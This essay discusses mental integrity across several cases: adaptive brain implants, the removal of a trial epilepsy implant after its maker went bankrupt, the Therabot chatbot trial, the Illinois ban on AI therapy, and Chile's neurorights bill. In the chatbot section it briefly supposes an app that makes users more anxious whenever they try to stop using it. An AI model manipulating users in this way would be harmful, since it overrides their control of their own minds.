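A patient who agrees to an adaptive implant knows that it will adjust the current by itself. She doesn't need to consent to each change, just as someone with an insulin pump doesn't need to consent to each dose. But her consent to a range of currents doesn't cover every effect those currents might have on her.

*Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 publications about removing neural devices, two-thirds of them on deep brain stimulation. In one trial, 4.2 per cent of procedures led to temporary changes in behaviour, most often confusion. Other work described patients who lost interest in things that had occupied them, or who became manic. By contrast, Taylor & Francis' *Epilepsy brain implant does not transform patients' sense of self or personality* reports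 a study in which patients with a self-adjusting epilepsy implant did not describe changes in their personality. The study relied on the patients' own accounts, though, and relatives might have noticed changes that the patients did not.

If a doctor warned the patient that her mood might fall and she accepted the risk, her consent covers a low mood, at least until she withdraws it. If nobody foresaw the change, it is hard to see how she could have agreed to it. Even so, the change might not infringe her right to mental integrity if only intended changes count. Birks and Buyx define the interest in mental integrity as an interest in others not intentionally altering one's mental states. Ligthart points out that a right defined this way would not cover even serious side effects, just because they were unintended. If the right ought to cover such effects, her clinician should look for changes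 of mood, tell her about them and ask again whether she wants to continue.

Her answer may depend on the current. Vooijs and colleagues describe a woman whose obsessive-compulsive disorder did not improve with stimulation, but who became noticeably happier and asked her doctors to continue. She may have valued being happy, or her wish to continue may have been another effect of the current. Her doctors could ask her again with the stimulator off. If she gave the same answer, there would be little reason to doubt it. If she wanted stimulation only while receiving it, neither answer would clearly be more her own. The test is also unsafe for some people. A few patients with Parkinson's disease nearly died in intensive care after doctors removed their stimulators.

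This is a reason for the patient and the clinician to share control. The patient cannot see her beta waves and may not notice that she has become reckless. In another case, a woman with depression refused to have her stimulator removed despite several suicide attempts that may have been connected with it. But only the patient can say whether steadier hands are worth a duller mood, and a clinician who considers only tremor may choose settings that she would reject. So the clinician should control the thresholds and the current limits, and the patient should be able to return to a familiar fixed setting, or switch the device off if that is safe. NeuroNews International's *Medtronic earns US FDA approval of "world's first" adaptive DBS system* reports Medtronic's claim that automatic adjustment minimises the need for patients to adjust the current by hand. That is convenient, but a patient with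 no manual control would have to wait for an appointment whenever the algorithm made her feel strange.

### Taking a device away

Human control of an implant can also harm the patient if the people in control do not act in her interest. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, had suffered from violent seizures since childhood and hardly left the house, according to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. In a trial by the company NeuroVista, surgeons implanted a device that warned her when a seizure was likely. She came to trust herself for the first time, and said of the device in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, "We became one."

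Then the company ran out of money. Leggett and her husband considered a second mortgage to keep the implant. Vooijs and colleagues, who call her patient R, report that she eventually but reluctantly consented to its removal, and described switching it off as the start of a period of mourning. Her consent made the operation lawful, but it does not rule out a complaint, since the alternative was an implant that nobody would maintain.

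*The ethics of explantation* points out that removing an implant is both an operation and the end of a treatment. Leggett could refuse the operation, but refusing could not make the company keep supporting the device. It is also unclear whether ending that support interferes with her mind or merely stops helping it. On Ienca and Andorno's test, it probably doesn't infringe mental integrity, because the company did not manipulate her neural signals. It might on the view that any significant interference counts, especially if the device had become part of how she thought. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* considers the implications of the philosophical claim that a mind can extend into the devices a person relies on. If it can, switching off Leggett's implant was closer to damaging her mind than to withdrawing a device she used.

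The review by Vooijs and colleagues also describes a bolder proposal, in which a patient who has lived with an implant becomes a "postoperative symbiotic person" who must give separate consent before anyone removes the device. The second consent is sensible, but it doesn't require a new person, because any competent patient can refuse surgery. It is also unclear why anything the woman agreed to when she joined the trial should bind the woman who has the implant now, if they are different people.

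A positive obligation on the state to regulate trials would better protect patients like Leggett. The state could require a company to set aside money, before the first operation, to support the implants of people who benefit. Some researchers worry that lifelong support would cost so much that trials would never start, leaving other people with epilepsy worse off. This concern is a reason to limit the duty, for example to maintaining the existing device without upgrading it, but not to leave the whole risk with the patient.

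### A chatbot as therapist

Therapy by chatbot changes the mind through words, and the user normally wants the change. A depressed person who asks an app for help has consented to its influence, so the app does not infringe her mental integrity merely because no human wrote its replies. It could infringe her mental integrity if it influenced her without her knowledge, for instance by making her more anxious whenever she tried to stop using it.

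The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms who had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) mentions 106 participants, presumably those who used the chatbot. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot did better than the waiting list for all three groups.

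The 51 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's effect if some users would have recovered anyway, so the comparison with the waiting list matters more. That comparison is the right one for people who would otherwise get no treatment, but it is of little use to someone who could see a therapist soon. Participants also said they trusted Therabot about as much as a mental health professional, but trust helps only if the advice is good, and it may make users less likely to question a bad reply.

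A trial of this size also cannot rule out rare but serious harm. If one user in 200 received dangerous advice, there would be about a 59 per cent chance that a group of 106 included no such user. A clinician who read the conversations might catch a dangerous reply, but might also read it too late. The trial does not show whether such supervision helps, because it compared the chatbot only with a waiting list.

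### The Illinois law

Illinois has not waited for that evidence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since 1 August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public. They may use AI for paperwork and for some support tasks, such as keeping records, if they take full responsibility for it. They may not let it do any of four things:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
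- communicate therapeutically with clients
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states.

Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

The Act therefore requires different amounts of human control for different tasks. A program may draft a treatment plan if a therapist approves it, but the program may not discuss it with the client, even if the therapist monitors the whole conversation.

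The Illinois law rests mainly on safety, not on the client's rights. Its stated purpose is to protect consumers from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a further aim, to protect the jobs of the state's therapists, which is unrelated to mental integrity. If the law rested on the client's control over her own mind, her informed consent should make a difference. The Act does require consent before a therapist uses AI on a recorded or transcribed session, but consent does not allow a client to get therapy from a chatbot, even if she fully understands it and prefers it. The ban on detecting emotions does not clearly protect mental privacy, since human therapists spend much of their day detecting emotions, and the Act gives no separate reason for the ban.

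As with autonomous surgery, a state may wait for evidence of safety before it allows therapy by chatbot. But a law justified by safety should change if the evidence does, and the Act has no exception for a chatbot shown to be safe. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would exempt research at academic medical centres until 2030, provided that the AI supplements licensed professionals rather than replaces them. Even under the bill, then, researchers probably could not test whether a chatbot is safe without a professional.

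The law may also lead some people to use worse chatbots. It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. A general-purpose companion app might try to claim the last exemption. Heinz and his colleagues warn that such apps are engaging but nobody has trained or evaluated them for clinical symptoms. If people in Illinois who cannot afford a therapist use these apps instead of something like Therabot, the law could make those people less safe.

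### New rights or existing ones

Unlike Illinois, which regulated a profession, Chile set out to protect the mind explicitly. In December 2020, its Senate approved a bill on "neurorights" and a draft constitutional reform, according to *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?*. The bill aimed to protect physical and mental integrity through the privacy of neural data, freedom of decision and fair access to mind-enhancing technologies. It also required companies to tell users about side effects and gave people a right to "voluntarily control the functions of any devices connected to one's brain".

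That last right comes closer to requiring human control than anything in the European Convention, and it gives the control to the user. A strict reading could forbid adaptive stimulation, which is useful because the device works without her direction. A more sensible reading would require that she be able to switch the device off or return it to a fixed setting. Even that would have done little for Leggett, who could not control an implant that no company would support.

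Other proposals are broader. *A Latin American perspective on neurodiplomacy* describes four rights that scholars proposed in 2017: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The last protects a stable sense of oneself. Supporters argue that these new rights are precise enough to create duties and likely to win international agreement.

The obvious objection is that people already have most of these rights. A doctor who puts electrodes in a patient's brain without consent violates her bodily integrity, whatever the effect on her mind. The right to private life is flexible enough to cover new kinds of interference, and the worst cases fall under the absolute bans on torture and on forced changes of belief. An advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council leaned towards this view and asked the bodies that monitor human rights treaties to clarify the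 existing rights in new comments.

Supporters of new rights can reply that a right to bodily integrity does not address the main objection to stimulating someone's brain from outside the skull. The person objects to the effect on their mind, and the effect on their body may be tiny. Courts have decided few such cases. Under existing law, a judge would have to decide whether an interference was significant and whether the state had justified it, with little guidance on either question. A company designing a headset therefore cannot easily tell what it may do.

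This is a good argument for clearer law, but not necessarily for a new right. A new right based on Ienca and Andorno's definition would cover less than European case law already does, and a right to control one's own mind would be no clearer than the right to private life. Statutes can give more definite answers to narrower questions, such as who pays for an implant after a trial ends, or whether a patient can return to her old settings without an appointment.
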